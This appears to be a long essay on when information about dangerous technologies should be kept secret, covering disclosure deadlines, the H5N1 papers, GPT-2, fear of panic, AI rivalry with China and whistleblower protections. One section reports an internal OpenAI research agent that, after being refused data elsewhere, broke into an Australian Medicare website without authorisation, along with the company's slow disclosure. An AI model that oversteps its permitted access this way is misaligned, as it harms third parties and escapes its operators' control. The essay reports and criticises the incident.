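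The secret got out before the official repair, but it had lasted long enough for people to prepare one. A software flaw needs to stay secret only for weeks or months, while information about a biological weapon may have to stay secret for decades.

Even when nobody is careless, a secret becomes less safe as more people learn it. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, imagine several people who all want what is best for everyone and can each publish a discovery. Each makes an honest but imperfect estimate of how much good publication would do. The most optimistic person publishes, even if everyone else thinks that is a mistake. The authors call this tendency the unilateralist's curse.

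In their model, each person's estimate is the true value of publishing plus a random error. If *p* is the probability that one person wrongly thinks publication is a good idea, and there are *N* people who decide independently, the probability that at least one of them publishes is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*

Suppose that publishing a fact would do moderate harm, with a true value of −1 on a scale where a person's typical error in estimating that value is 1. Each person then has about a 16% chance of mistakenly judging publication to be beneficial. If four people can each decide to publish, the chance that at least one does is about 50%, and with ten people it is over 80%, even though none of them is selfish or unusually foolish.

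Bostrom and colleagues suggest that people in this position should compare their reasoning, hold a vote, defer to an institution or demand stronger grounds before acting alone. Under one set of assumptions, if only one person can publish, they should do so if they estimate the value to be above zero. If four people can publish, each should do so only if their estimate is at least about 1. Bostrom and colleagues mention *The Progressive*'s hydrogen bomb article as a possible example of the curse, but say it may be too soon to tell whether publishing it was wrong.

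Daniel Ellsberg is an obvious counterexample. In 1971 he leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War. Most of his colleagues with access presumably thought leaking them would be wrong, so a vote among them would have kept the papers secret. Bostrom and colleagues reply that the vote could include outsiders, many of whom might have wanted the papers published. They also suspect people remember the unilateral acts that turned out well. The forum post *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* objects that lawsuits, lost promotions and prison already discourage people from acting alone, so more pressure to conform would prevent too much good. It accepts that sharing weapons technology calls for particular caution.

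The curse also works in reverse, which matters for government secrecy. When several parties must all agree before something happens, the most pessimistic of them decides. Suppose an agency, the White House and two companies could each veto a report whose publication would do moderate good. With the same figures as before, at least one of them would block it about half the time. The curse is therefore a reason for a lone researcher to hesitate before publishing a method, but also to distrust a system in which any one of many officials can stop a publication.

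### A worked example

The premises about attackers and defenders can support opposite conclusions, and an invented example shows how the balance between them depends on the numbers. Suppose that a laboratory finds a flaw in software that hospitals use. If it tells only the vendor, the repair takes 90 days. Attackers searching on their own need 200 days on average to find the flaw. Their waiting time is exponential, meaning that if they haven't found the flaw yet, their chance of finding it the next day is the same however long they have looked.

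The hospitals are exposed from the day the attackers find the flaw until the day of the repair. If the repair comes first, they are not exposed at all. The expected exposure in days is

90 − 200(1 − e^(−90/200)) ≈ 17.5

The attackers have about a 36% chance of finding the flaw before the repair, and if they do, they have it for about 48 days on average.

Secrecy is the better choice. If the laboratory publishes the flaw, more people work on the repair and it takes only 40 days, but attackers have a working method by day 10, which leaves the hospitals exposed for 30 days. They might also find the flaw during the first 10 days, but this adds less than a day to the average exposure.

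If attackers need only 60 days on average to find the flaw, secrecy leads to about 43 days of exposure, and publishing is the better choice. The two choices are about equal if attackers need 100 days on average.

| What the laboratory and vendor do | Exposure if attackers need 200 days | Exposure if attackers need 60 days |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the flaw secret and repair it in 90 days | 17.5 days | 43 days |
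| Publish it and repair it in 40 days | 30 days | 30 days |
| Keep it secret and repair it in 30 days | 2 days | 6 days |

The last row suggests that when attackers get faster, the best response is often to repair faster in secret, if the vendor can manage it. Leaks have the same effect as faster attackers. If the 90-day secret is as likely to leak on any given day as attackers are to find the flaw, the average time until attackers know about the flaw falls from 200 days to 100, and the advantage of secrecy disappears.

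The model treats every day of exposure as equally bad, although a published flaw may arm thousands of attackers and a rediscovered one only a single group. Counting that difference would strengthen the case for secrecy. The model also omits a benefit of publication, since hospitals that know about a flaw might disconnect the affected machines. It assumes that every hospital installs the repair at once, when in practice the repair shows attackers where to look. It considers only one flaw, but a laboratory that always keeps quiet may teach vendors that they can take their time. The most serious weakness is that the 200 days and the 60 days are invented, and a real laboratory would have to guess them.

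### Shorter deadlines for software flaws

Companies that look for software flaws now seem to think that attackers have become faster. Google's Project Zero, a team that searches for unknown flaws in widely used software, used to give vendors 90 days to repair a flaw and users another 30 to install the repair. On 13 November 2026 the team ended the extra 30 days. It will now publish the details after 90 days whether or not the vendor has repaired the flaw. The limit will fall to 60 days in February 2027 and 30 days in January 2028, according to Help Net Security's *Google Project Zero will disclose bugs after 90 days, fixed or not* (2026).

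Anthropic announced a similar change three days later. Help Net Security's *Anthropic vulnerability disclosure deadline drops to 30 days for serious bugs* (2026) reports that, for flaws Anthropic reports from January 2027, the deadline will be 30 days for serious ones, down from 90, and 45 days for the rest. Both organisations gave rediscovery as a reason. Project Zero added that waiting a month after a repair gave users a false sense of secrecy, because attackers could study the repair immediately.

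A deadline combines both approaches. The flaw stays secret while the vendor works on it, and the threat of publication discourages delay. But if the vendor misses the deadline, publication gives attackers an unrepaired flaw. Vendors told Project Zero that they worried about this, and that they might have to neglect more serious flaws to meet the team's deadlines. The security researcher Marcus Hutchins told ITPro that software maintainers would eventually "burn out and give up".

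The evidence on whether vendors can keep up is mixed. *SoK* found that they had so far kept meeting coordinated disclosure deadlines. However, Anthropic was tracking serious flaws that were still unpublished after the old 90-day limit, and it is giving the maintainers of the affected software another 30 days.

Project Zero has also tried publishing part of the information early. Under a trial policy that Willis (2025) announced, the team publicly names the affected vendor and product within about a week of reporting a flaw. It also says when the deadline expires, but keeps the technical details private. Users learn that a problem exists, and the vendor knows that they are watching. This creates some attention hazard because hackers learn which product to examine, but finding the flaw still takes work.

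OpenAI's plan for critical flaws, described in Help Net Security's *AI-found bugs are expected to rise* (2026), is more cautious. Maintainers would first build and test a repair. They would then tell the organisations best placed to protect other people, such as companies that host websites, followed by governments and then a wider group. Everyone else would be told when the repair was ready. OpenAI warns that "even limited details can reveal a vulnerability", which is a fair objection to naming the product early.

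### The bird flu papers of 2011 and 2012

In biology, the best-known test of the argument came from two papers on H5N1, a bird flu virus that rarely infected people but killed more than half of those it was known to have infected. Research teams led by Ron Fouchier in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin had shown that the virus could become able to spread through the air between mammals. This was an important warning about a possible pandemic, but the details could also help someone cause one.

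The US government sent both papers to the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), an independent committee that advises it on research that could be misused. In December 2011 the board unanimously recommended publishing the general conclusions without the details that would let someone repeat the experiments. The government agreed, according to the *Press Statement on the NSABB Review of H5N1 Research* (2011), and said it was working on a way to give the full details to people with a legitimate need for them.

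The board's recommendation was not binding. *One Study, Two Paths* (Holtcamp, 2012) reports that the journals agreed to it, but that *Science* insisted on a written plan for sharing the missing details with responsible scientists. In January, 39 flu researchers agreed to suspend such experiments for 60 days, but the pause lasted about a year. In February, 22 scientists and health officials from 11 countries, meeting at the World Health Organization, called for full publication.

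The board met again in March to consider revised versions of the papers. NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) records a unanimous vote for publishing Kawaoka's paper in full, and a 12 to 6 vote for publishing the data, methods and conclusions of Fouchier's after some scientific clarifications. The majority thought the revised papers would not enable anyone to misuse the research in the near term. They expected the results to help officials watch for dangerous changes in wild viruses, and feared that American secrecy would harm international cooperation on pandemics. The minority thought Fouchier's paper was directly useful to an attacker and that health services were not equipped to make much use of it.

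The board's members therefore disagreed about how much the details would help attackers and how much they would help defenders. Practical problems also hindered the seemingly sensible compromise of giving the details only to the people who needed them. Ken Berns, a board member, told Holtcamp that officials "couldn't make redaction work", because there was no good international system for sharing the details with those people and no agency was willing to run one.

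The reversal doesn't prove that the original advice was wrong, because the papers had changed and the board had new evidence, some of it from a classified briefing that outsiders could not check. Even when it was most worried, the board still wanted the public to know that the virus could become able to spread between mammals.

US policy later moved the decision to an earlier stage. *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens* (Epstein, 2025) describes a series of rules under which officials review risky experiments before funding them. Early review makes sense because a finished paper is very hard to contain once editors, reviewers and colleagues have read it. But the rules cover only government-funded research, and private companies do most of the work on frontier AI models.

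### GPT-2 and the publication of AI research

AI researchers had their own early argument about publication in 2019. In February OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that wrote fairly convincing text, but withheld the larger versions because it feared people would use them to mass-produce fake reviews, comments and news. It then released the model in stages and called this "an experiment in responsible disclosure". "Responsible disclosure" is a term from computer security. By November OpenAI had released the largest version.

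Critics also used arguments from computer security. Two master's students at Brown University built and published their own version of GPT-2 to show that attackers could easily do the same. Researchers at the University of Washington made Grover, a model designed to write fake news, and published its code because they thought defenders needed to study such models. The students were right that OpenAI could not keep its model secret for long, but OpenAI had already announced GPT-2 and described how it worked, which made it easier to copy than to build the first time.

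Shevlane and Dafoe thought that both sides relied too much on the comparison with software. Nobody can repair people's habit of trusting a familiar voice the way a programmer repairs a line of code. They described thieves who used artificial speech to imitate a company's chief executive on the phone. Warning everyone to distrust voices would also do harm, because people would then distrust real calls. Programs that detect fake text may not solve the problem, because attackers can use the same programs to find the fakes that escape detection. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively concluded that publication would reduce security in a significant fraction of cases in AI, and more often than in computer security.

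GPT-2 was a very weak model by present standards, and their conclusion fits some of today's dangers better than others. When a model finds a flaw in banking software, an ordinary software repair can fix it, so there are strong reasons to publish the flaw eventually. Help with biological weapons is much closer to their examples of threats that have no easy defence. A single rule for publishing "AI research" would probably be too strict for software flaws or too lax for biological weapons.

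### Methods, warnings and rules

The argument for withholding information is strongest when it describes a method. The argument is nearly as strong for evidence that reveals the method, although a laboratory can often publish a test score without the answers.

Hiding the existence of a risk is much harder to justify. After so many public warnings about AI and hacking, hackers learn very little from another one, but it may persuade a hospital to install security patches sooner. The exception is when so few people have thought of a risk that the idea itself is dangerous. In 1939, as Bostrom and colleagues recount, the physicist Joseph Rotblat realised that splitting uranium might start a chain reaction of unprecedented power, and at first he vowed to tell nobody. A laboratory whose model discovers a new kind of attack could be in a similar position, as some feared in the codebreaking cases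 of 2026. Even then, the idea may not stay secret for long, since others may be close to finding it, as Rotblat correctly assumed of scientists doing similar experiments.

Information about how large or how near a danger is can help attackers as well as defenders. An attacker might learn from a detailed test report which model to use, but an estimate of when criminals will have such a model would mainly help defenders. Too much secrecy about the size of a danger can also lead people to publish methods carelessly. Holtcamp describes researchers who published a study of a mouse virus without access to classified information about the spread of smallpox, so neither they nor the journal's editors could properly judge how dangerous the technique might be if misused.

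Most of the premises of the argument for secrecy don't hold for the rules or for the identities of the people who decide. A hacker gains nothing from knowing which official can delay a model or how a company can appeal. Developers might train a model to score just below a published threshold, but that justifies hiding only the test questions and perhaps the exact threshold, not the whole procedure. Bostrom notes that policies restricting information have often served special interests, and that outsiders have reason to be sceptical when insiders say their dealings must stay private. Shevlane and Dafoe deliberately left accountability and civilian control out of their calculation, so even a correct finding that publication reduces security would not settle whether to publish.

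The NSABB's March 2012 report shows how much officials can publish about a decision of this kind. Although the decision concerned a virus that might have caused a pandemic, the board published its vote, the majority's reasons and the minority's objections without explaining how to make the virus. By contrast, the White House has withheld its entire framework for testing AI models.

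## Fear of panic, rivalry and commercial interest as reasons for silence

People who know about AI's security risks may keep quiet for reasons that have nothing to do with attackers. An official may worry that the public will panic, or that frightened voters will slow American companies down. A company may want to avoid lawsuits, and an employee may want to keep a job. Few people admit to such motives, and someone who has them may also have a good security reason. The claimed security reason is easier to check than the motive, because it depends on whether someone could misuse the information and whether secrecy would make that harder.

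### Fear of panic

Officials who expect panic think bad news will make people act so rashly that the news does more harm than the danger. Some have withheld information for this reason. Clarke recounts in *Panic* (2002) that during the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, the operator's representatives did not tell even government officials how serious it was, to "ease the level of panic and concern". Officials and experts who knew that the tsunami of December 2004 might be coming also decided not to warn people for fear of panic, according to a note added to the essay *Fear of Fear* (2003).

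Sociologists who study disasters have found that mass panic is rare. E. L. Quarantelli, a co-founder of the Disaster Research Center, told Clarke that he could cite only "a very few marginal instances" of panic from the center's nearly 700 field studies. *The Sociology of Panic* (Quarantelli 2001) also describes a Swedish radio programme that presented a fictitious nuclear accident as news. Within an hour, other media were reporting widespread panic. A later survey found that fewer than 10% of the audience had believed the programme, fewer than 1% had acted on it, and nobody had fled.

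People sometimes react too calmly to danger. In 1977, 165 people died in a fire at a Kentucky nightclub. Some screamed and pushed once the flames entered the room, but most had queued quietly for the exits, and Clarke thinks more would have survived if they had felt a sense of urgency sooner. An official who delays a warning to keep people calm may therefore cause deaths.

According to *Common Misconceptions about Disasters*, people usually panic only when they believe they are about to be trapped, the ways out seem to be closing, flight looks like the only hope, and nobody is there to help. A report that AI could help someone make a biological weapon creates none of these conditions, although an actual outbreak might.

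In *Elites and Panic* (2008), Clarke and Chess propose that people in power may fear panic, cause it, or panic themselves, and they draw on the American anthrax attacks of 2001. The idea is now usually called "elite panic". It is a useful warning, but Clarke and Chess call their argument "evocative, not definitive", and it is easy to misuse because almost any official caution can be called panic. For example, when Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic alarmed Congress in September 2026, Axios used the word "panic" in the headline of Solender's *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (2026), but the article reported that two senators had pressed their leaders for a vote on a bill.

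The public has also reacted to frightening news about AI in fairly ordinary ways, such as voting, rather than panicking. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites an NBC exit poll in which more than half of voters said that AI and data centres had weighed heavily in their choice of candidates, a reaction the White House may dislike.

None of the officials who withheld the AI testing framework or CAISI's reports cited fear of panic, so whether it influenced them is a guess. If it did, what they withheld would show it. Fear of attackers is a reason to hide methods, but fear of panic is a reason to hide how large or near the danger is, even when that information would not help an attacker.

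False reassurance also makes later warnings less credible. The US Army said no chemicals could escape while it destroyed its old chemical weapons. Some mustard gas and sarin did escape, and the Army then said nearby communities had been in no danger. Clarke cites researchers who found that many people no longer trusted the Army's promises, and points out that these people might not believe it in a real emergency.

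### Bank runs and markets

The disaster research does not settle whether frightening news could cause a financial panic. Quarantelli explicitly leaves out the economic literature on the subject, and most of his evidence comes from fires, earthquakes and similar emergencies.

A bank run can happen even when every depositor is acting rationally. A bank lends out most of its deposits, so it cannot repay everyone at once. In 1983 the economists Douglas Diamond and Philip Dybvig showed that even a sound bank can fail if enough depositors expect the others to withdraw, because each then has good reason to withdraw first. Someone who lets a stranger go ahead in a burning building may lose a few seconds, but a depositor who does so in a bank run may lose their savings. The depositor's situation is quite similar to the closing exit in the list of conditions for panic.

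An official who knew that AI could break into banks would have a better reason to fear publicity than one who imagined crowds in the streets, because the news could start a bank run. Alan Greenspan, then head of the US central bank, had a similar worry before the year 2000, when many people expected old computers to misread the date. Deposit insurance makes runs less likely, but it generally covers bank failures and not theft by hackers, which is what people would fear here. The market reaction to the encryption warnings of December 2026 is more relevant to this question than any study of how people behave in a fire.

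Even so, the risk of a run justifies only a short delay. Banks and regulators could use the time to arrange emergency cash, repair what they can and agree on what to tell customers. If months pass without any preparation, the delay is not protecting depositors. Secrecy could also cost other investors money, since people who hear a private warning could sell their shares first.

### Rivalry with China

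Many people in Washington believe that the United States has to stay ahead of China in AI. This belief can easily lead them to see too much talk of AI's dangers as a risk, because frightened voters may demand strict rules, which may slow American companies and allow China to overtake them.

The belief has affected policy. CBS News reported in September 2026 that the White House was pressing ahead with advanced AI, despite warnings from inside Anthropic, because of the prevailing view that the country must outpace China. President Trump said that "China could not be happier" about Americans' opposition to data centres. He had also justified his December 2025 order against state AI laws partly by the need to keep pace with China, according to Lau, Tolentino and colleagues (2026), in *December 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup*. These examples show that rivalry is a reason for having fewer rules,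 but there is weaker evidence that officials keep quiet about dangers for the same reason, because proving it would take a leaked memo or an official's admission.

The government's record on chips makes the argument look inconsistent. By 11 May, the Commerce Department had approved the sale of nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips to Chinese buyers, according to licensing records released in November by the chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee. None had been shipped by then, and Nvidia says it has since halted shipments of the model concerned. Supporters of such sales argue that they keep Chinese firms dependent on American technology. Even so, approving the sale of AI hardware to a rival makes it hard for the government to explain why its own citizens cannot read seven pages of testing procedure.

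Some secrecy towards China is plainly justified. If the NSA found that an American model could break into a particular Chinese or American network, Chinese intelligence would want to know. To distinguish security reasons for secrecy from political ones, one can ask whose behaviour the information would change. Security is the reason for withholding information that would help Chinese engineers or spies. If publication would mainly change how Americans vote, the reason is political, which is a poor reason for secrecy in a democracy.

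### Rivalry between agencies

Secrecy may also result from a contest over who judges AI models. The Hindustan Times article describes the June executive order as a win for National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who wanted model testing to give more weight to security. Some officials were upset because they thought the order gave a new group the work CAISI already did. They saw the halt to CAISI's reports as a sign that Cairncross and his allies wanted more control. A White House memo on national security that month mentioned security officials in its section on AI threats but left CAISI out.

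The White House had already removed CAISI's leader, the former Anthropic researcher Collin Burns, in April, four days after he took charge. Transformer describes a "war of influence" among presidential advisers, cabinet members and business leaders over the decision to block Mythos 5 and Fable 5. CAISI seems to have tested the model days before it went offline, but its results apparently had little effect on the decision.

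An agency that alone holds the test results is hard to overrule, so agencies have a reason to guard them, even from one another. The public can lose access as an unintended result of this rivalry. CAISI, a civilian body, used to share its findings, but security agencies seldom do, so the public learns less when security agencies win control of the results.

Much of this account comes from unnamed officials, some of whom were on the losing side. Giving the NSA the lead is also defensible, since the agency knows far more about hacking than the Commerce Department does. But a security rule should depend on what a document contains. The June instruction covered all of CAISI's model assessments, whether or not they contained anything useful to an attacker, which fits a dispute over control better than a judgement about particular secrets.

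### Securitisation

Political scientists have a more general theory, called securitisation, of how the public loses control of an issue. Ole Wæver first proposed the idea, and he, Barry Buzan and Jaap de Wilde later developed it into a full framework in *Security* (1998). In this theory, someone with authority declares that something valuable, such as a nation, faces a threat to its existence, and that ordinary procedures are too slow to save it. If the audience accepts this, leaders can take emergency measures that would otherwise be unacceptable, including secrecy. On this view, "security" is partly something people do by speaking. Buzan and his colleagues generally preferred to handle problems through normal politics where possible.

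In securitisation theory, somebody first describes a danger loudly, and the public then loses sight of how decisions about it are made. Fear of panic doesn't explain this pattern, because officials who fear panic try to play the danger down. The pattern is close to what happened with AI in 2026, when politicians described Mythos in vivid terms while the government classified its test and kept the framework private. The order that gave Anthropic 90 minutes to withdraw two models also looks like an emergency measure.

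But the process is far from complete. Congress is debating bills in public, California has its own law, and voters went to the polls in November. The United States also had little ordinary regulation of frontier models for securitisation to replace. The theory can't be used to judge whether the threat is real, because Buzan and his colleagues studied how people come to treat something as a security matter, which can happen with both real and imaginary dangers. The idea is more useful as a warning that the word "security" can end an argument before anyone has explained which part of the subject needs to be secret.

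### The breach of the Medicare portal

AI companies decide what to disclose about most of their internal incidents, and when. A company that discloses an incident may face lawsuits, stricter laws and lost customers, but it usually faces no consequences for staying silent if nobody else knows. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into a statistics website belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance programme. Nobody in the Australian government heard about it for almost three months.

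Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the breach from nearly 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government gave to parliament. OpenAI had asked an internal agent, which lacked the usual safeguards of public models, to research medical spending. After failing to get non-public data from one Australian institute, the agent turned to the Medicare site and found a way to make the server carry out its instructions without a password. It read parts of internal files and settings and wrote a small test file.

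| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent breaks into the website |
| 12 August at the latest | OpenAI's security team records the breach after reviewing past agent activity |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails an address that Services Australia, the agency in charge, uses for tips from the public |
| 11 September | The agency's staff find the email in a daily check |
| 15 September | They confirm the flaw |
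| About 19 September | The prime minister's office and the national cyber officials hear of it |
| 24 September | Australians learn of it from Prime Minister Anthony Albanese |

The harm appears to have been small. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that the site held no individual patient records and that OpenAI said it had found no sign that the agent reached any. Albanese was angrier about the delay and the use of a public mailbox. Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency* reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, admitted to Albanese that the company's protocols "were not up to scratch here".

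Commercial interest cannot explain all 84 days, because for nearly eight weeks OpenAI apparently did not know what its agent had done, which is a separate worry. The company then knew for at least four weeks before it sent the email. It attributed that gap to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. Some checking is sensible, since a false report would waste the agency's time. But Services Australia's staff confirmed the flaw within four days of reading the email, and they could have started in August if OpenAI had told them then.

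On 16 September OpenAI published a framework for reporting its models' misbehaviour, together with six cases that did not include the Medicare breach. Tom's Hardware explains that cases involving another organisation go on a "Slow Track", although OpenAI says it intends to publish a first notice of these as soon as possible. OpenAI had a good reason to delay publication in this case, because describing the breach before the agency had repaired its website might have helped other hackers. That does not justify the four weeks before the email, since the same risk made it more urgent to tell the agency.

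The Australian government was also managing the news. Its staff worried in messages that OpenAI might announce the breach before they were ready. Services Australia had not itself detected the intrusion, so OpenAI controlled the timing. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that Hugging Face, by contrast, announced the attack against it on 16 July, before it knew who was responsible, and that OpenAI came forward five days later. A company has much less control over disclosure when its victim has noticed the intrusion and is free to talk.

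California's disclosure law, SB 53, might not have helped, because the Medicare agent was internal. A California State Assembly bill analysis shows that lawmakers amended the bill so that developers need not publish risk assessments for models they use only internally. The state receives summaries and keeps them confidential. Constantin's *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (2026) reports that OpenAI, which had once opposed SB 53, asked California to strengthen it after the Hugging Face attack.

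### The charge that companies exaggerate

Critics often accuse AI companies of the opposite fault, exaggerating the danger of their products to sell them. A model described as "too dangerous to release" sounds very powerful, which may impress investors and customers. Talk of danger may also lead to rules that only large companies can afford to follow.

The charge of commercial motive is partly plausible. Anthropic got enormous publicity from withholding Mythos, and more than 100 specialists and company leaders said that the model was not uniquely good at hacking. But talk of danger can also hurt sales. The government pulled two of Anthropic's models from the market in June, which a company interested only in selling more would hardly welcome. Mozilla's repair of hundreds of bugs also suggests that the claims about Mythos had a substantial basis.

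The two charges are compatible, because a company could gain both by boasting about what its models can do and by keeping quiet about what went wrong. CBS News reported, for example, that Altman said publicly that OpenAI had submitted its Astra model for government review and called the process "productive". Neither OpenAI nor the government has to publish the results. The best protection against both exaggeration and concealment is evidence that outsiders can check. A count of repaired flaws in somebody else's software is much harder to inflate than a warning, and a rule that sets a deadline for reporting incidents gives companies less freedom to choose when to disclose them.

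### OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers

Employees can disclose information their company wants to keep private, but they risk their jobs. OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang, around the start of October 2026. Two of them had helped investigate the Hugging Face attack, and Korbak had been the main technical contact for METR and Redwood Research, the outside groups that examined it.

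Korbak says that OpenAI told him it was firing him because of how he communicated with METR, but gave no details and put nothing in writing. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job", he wrote, in a post reproduced in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). He believes he was really fired for warning for months that the company was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think. Balesni says OpenAI accused him of talking too much to outside safety groups and implied that he had leaked company secrets, which he denies. The three researchers wrote in their letter that he removed sensitive details before sharing material, according to Global News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

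Wang says OpenAI gave a different reason for firing her, that she had opened an executive's email. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports her saying that she had once needed access to the inbox for work and could not get the IT department to remove it. According to the letter, she clicked on a sensitive message by accident and told the executive. Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter* reports that the three also denied being the source of a news article about OpenAI's plans for models that would be harder to monitor.

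OpenAI says an investigation found that the people it dismissed had violated clear policies on sensitive information more than once, and that the problem went beyond their dealings with an outside evaluator. In a statement that ETV Bharat's *Parted Ways For 'Breach Of Trust'* (2026) prints in full, the company says there was a "significant breach of trust" beyond what the letter described, and that the dismissals had nothing to do with raising safety concerns. It also says it agrees with the letter's recommendations and is finalising contracts with outside assessors.

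Outsiders cannot tell who is right. OpenAI has published no evidence of the violations, perhaps because it prefers to keep employment matters private, and METR declined to comment. A company needs to stop staff from leaking the design of its models, which a foreign intelligence service would want. But OpenAI has called the information "sensitive", a word that could also describe a customer list or an embarrassing email, without saying that it would help an attacker. OpenAI's claim would be more convincing if an independent person with access to the files confirmed that it would.

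The dismissals may discourage others from speaking even if OpenAI's account is correct. Employees who do not know exactly what their colleagues did wrong cannot tell which conversations with outsiders are safe, so the cautious choice is to have fewer of them. Elon Musk's xAI also faces such an accusation. Law360's *Former XAI Engineer Says He Was Fired Over Safety Warnings* reports that a former engineer has sued the company, saying it fired him after he repeatedly raised concerns about its chatbot.

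### Whistleblower protection

California's SB 53 gives some employees of AI companies legal protection when they report dangers. *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, an analysis by the legal research institute LawAI, explains that the law protects any employee who reports a violation of it, including a company's false statements about its safety measures. If a catastrophic risk breaks no law, only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents are protected when they report it, and it is unclear how many people that includes.

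Employees covered by the law may report to the state's attorney general, a federal authority, a superior or a colleague who can investigate. The law, whose text is available from Counsel Stack, also forbids contracts that prevent such reports. It doesn't cover reports to journalists or outside evaluators such as METR, so it would probably not have protected most of what Korbak and Balesni say they were dismissed for. It also doesn't protect contractors, although companies often hire them to test models.

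The law's definition of catastrophic risk leaves an even larger gap for national security, because it includes a cyberattack only if the AI acts without meaningful human oversight. LawAI concludes that the law does not cover an attack directed by a person, however large. An employee who learned that a foreign state was using the company's model to attack power stations might therefore have no protection under this part of the law.

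The penalties under SB 53 are small for companies of this size. The state can fine an employer up to $10,000 for retaliation and up to $1 million for other violations. A dismissed employee can also sue for damages, and LawAI notes that the burden of proof then shifts in the employee's favour. Large developers have to provide an anonymous internal channel, update the person who made the report every month and inform the board every quarter.

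No federal law specifically protects AI whistleblowers. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the Artificial Intelligence Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025. It would protect contractors and former employees, and it would cover reports of dangers to national security as well as public safety. He tried to speed it through the Senate in late September 2026, but it was still pending on 5 November, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026). If it does not pass before the new Congress meets in January, someone will have to reintroduce it.

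### Limits of attention

Some of the silence occurs without anyone suppressing information. OpenAI's email about Medicare reached Services Australia at 2.42 am, and nobody there read it for almost 36 hours, because staff checked that inbox once a day and it attracted many hoaxes. The public is in a similar position with system cards and risk reports, which are free to read but long and technical, and most people have no particular reason to open one.

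Lawmakers also lack experience of the technology. NPR's *As Congress confronts AI, Senate lawmakers are shut off* (2026) reports that Senate staff could use three basic chatbots but not more capable agents such as OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code, which are the subject of much of the debate. The Senate worries that these tools might leak its data. This is a real security concern, though Adam Kovacevich, who heads a technology industry group, considers it a pretext for moving slowly. Whatever the motive, people who have never watched an agent work on its own for hours will find it harder to ask good questions about one.

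News habits probably contribute to the silence too. A senator's remark that AI broke into almost all classified systems makes a better headline than the later explanation that testers had found certain flaws. The Chinese chip approvals dated from May or earlier, but the records came out in November, when a scandal involving Nvidia's chief executive had made chip exports a big story. These are only examples, and showing how much reporters overlook would take a study of coverage.

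Low public demand is the least convincing part of this explanation. Most Americans want Congress to regulate AI, and many voted with AI in mind. They may want action more than test results, but that doesn't mean they don't care. Silence caused by inattention usually ends once somebody asks, but the government's testing framework is still unpublished despite repeated requests and a lawsuit.

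## The encryption warnings of late 2026

In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic found weaknesses in some of the encryption that protects the internet and reported them to the US government. The companies and the government then had to decide what to tell everyone else. On 2 December the NSA warned the public of a threat but did not describe the discoveries. By then, rumours about a different, harmless discovery had alarmed companies and investors. The episode tests most of the reasons for secrecy, because officials had to warn many people without revealing a dangerous method.

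### Public-key encryption and its replacement

Older ciphers work only if both sides already share a secret key. This is impractical online, where a browser and a bank's website may never have connected before. Public-key encryption gives the bank two keys, a public one that anybody can use to lock a message and a private one that unlocks it. The link between them is a calculation that is easy to do but extremely hard to reverse. In RSA, one of the oldest systems, the calculation is multiplying two large prime numbers, and reversing it means working out the primes from their product. Elliptic-curve cryptography relies on a different problem and needs much shorter keys. Computers mainly use public-key methods to agree on a temporary key for the rest of a session, and to sign messages so that the recipient can check who sent them.

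Nobody has proved that the hard direction is hard. The Record recounts that in 1994 the mathematician Peter Shor published a fast method for solving it on a quantum computer, but today's quantum computers are far too small to use the method on real keys. Post-quantum cryptography runs on ordinary computers and relies on problems that seem hard even for quantum ones. The two main American standards are ML-KEM, for agreeing on keys, and ML-DSA, for signatures. Both use lattices, which are regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions. Because the mathematics is different, the new standards should also remain secure if an AI model finds a weakness in RSA or elliptic curves.

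Spies can record encrypted data now and read it once they can break the encryption, a tactic usually called "harvest now, decrypt later" (House Republican Policy Committee, 2026). Switching to better encryption later does not protect data they have already recorded. Digital signatures are less of a problem, because a forger has to break the system while people still trust it.

The mathematician Michele Mosca reduced the danger to a sum. Let *x* be the number of years that data must stay secret, *y* the years an organisation needs to switch to new encryption, and *z* the years until someone can break the old encryption. Some of the data will be exposed if

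*x* + *y* > *z*

A hospital that must keep records private for 20 years and needs four years to switch to new encryption is already late unless the old encryption lasts another 24 years. A threat can therefore be urgent long before anyone can carry it out. A new weakness shortens the time the old encryption will last, and in this case outsiders don't know by how much.

The switch is slow because it requires replacing a vast amount of software and some hardware, as the National Academies point out. In June 2026 President Trump ordered agencies to switch their most valuable systems by 2030 or 2031, depending on the use. The White House's fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Secures the Nation Against Advanced Cryptographic Attacks* (2026), gives advancing quantum technology as the reason.

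### Anthropic's lattice papers and the undisclosed discoveries

Much of the confusion in November and December came from mixing up two sets of findings.

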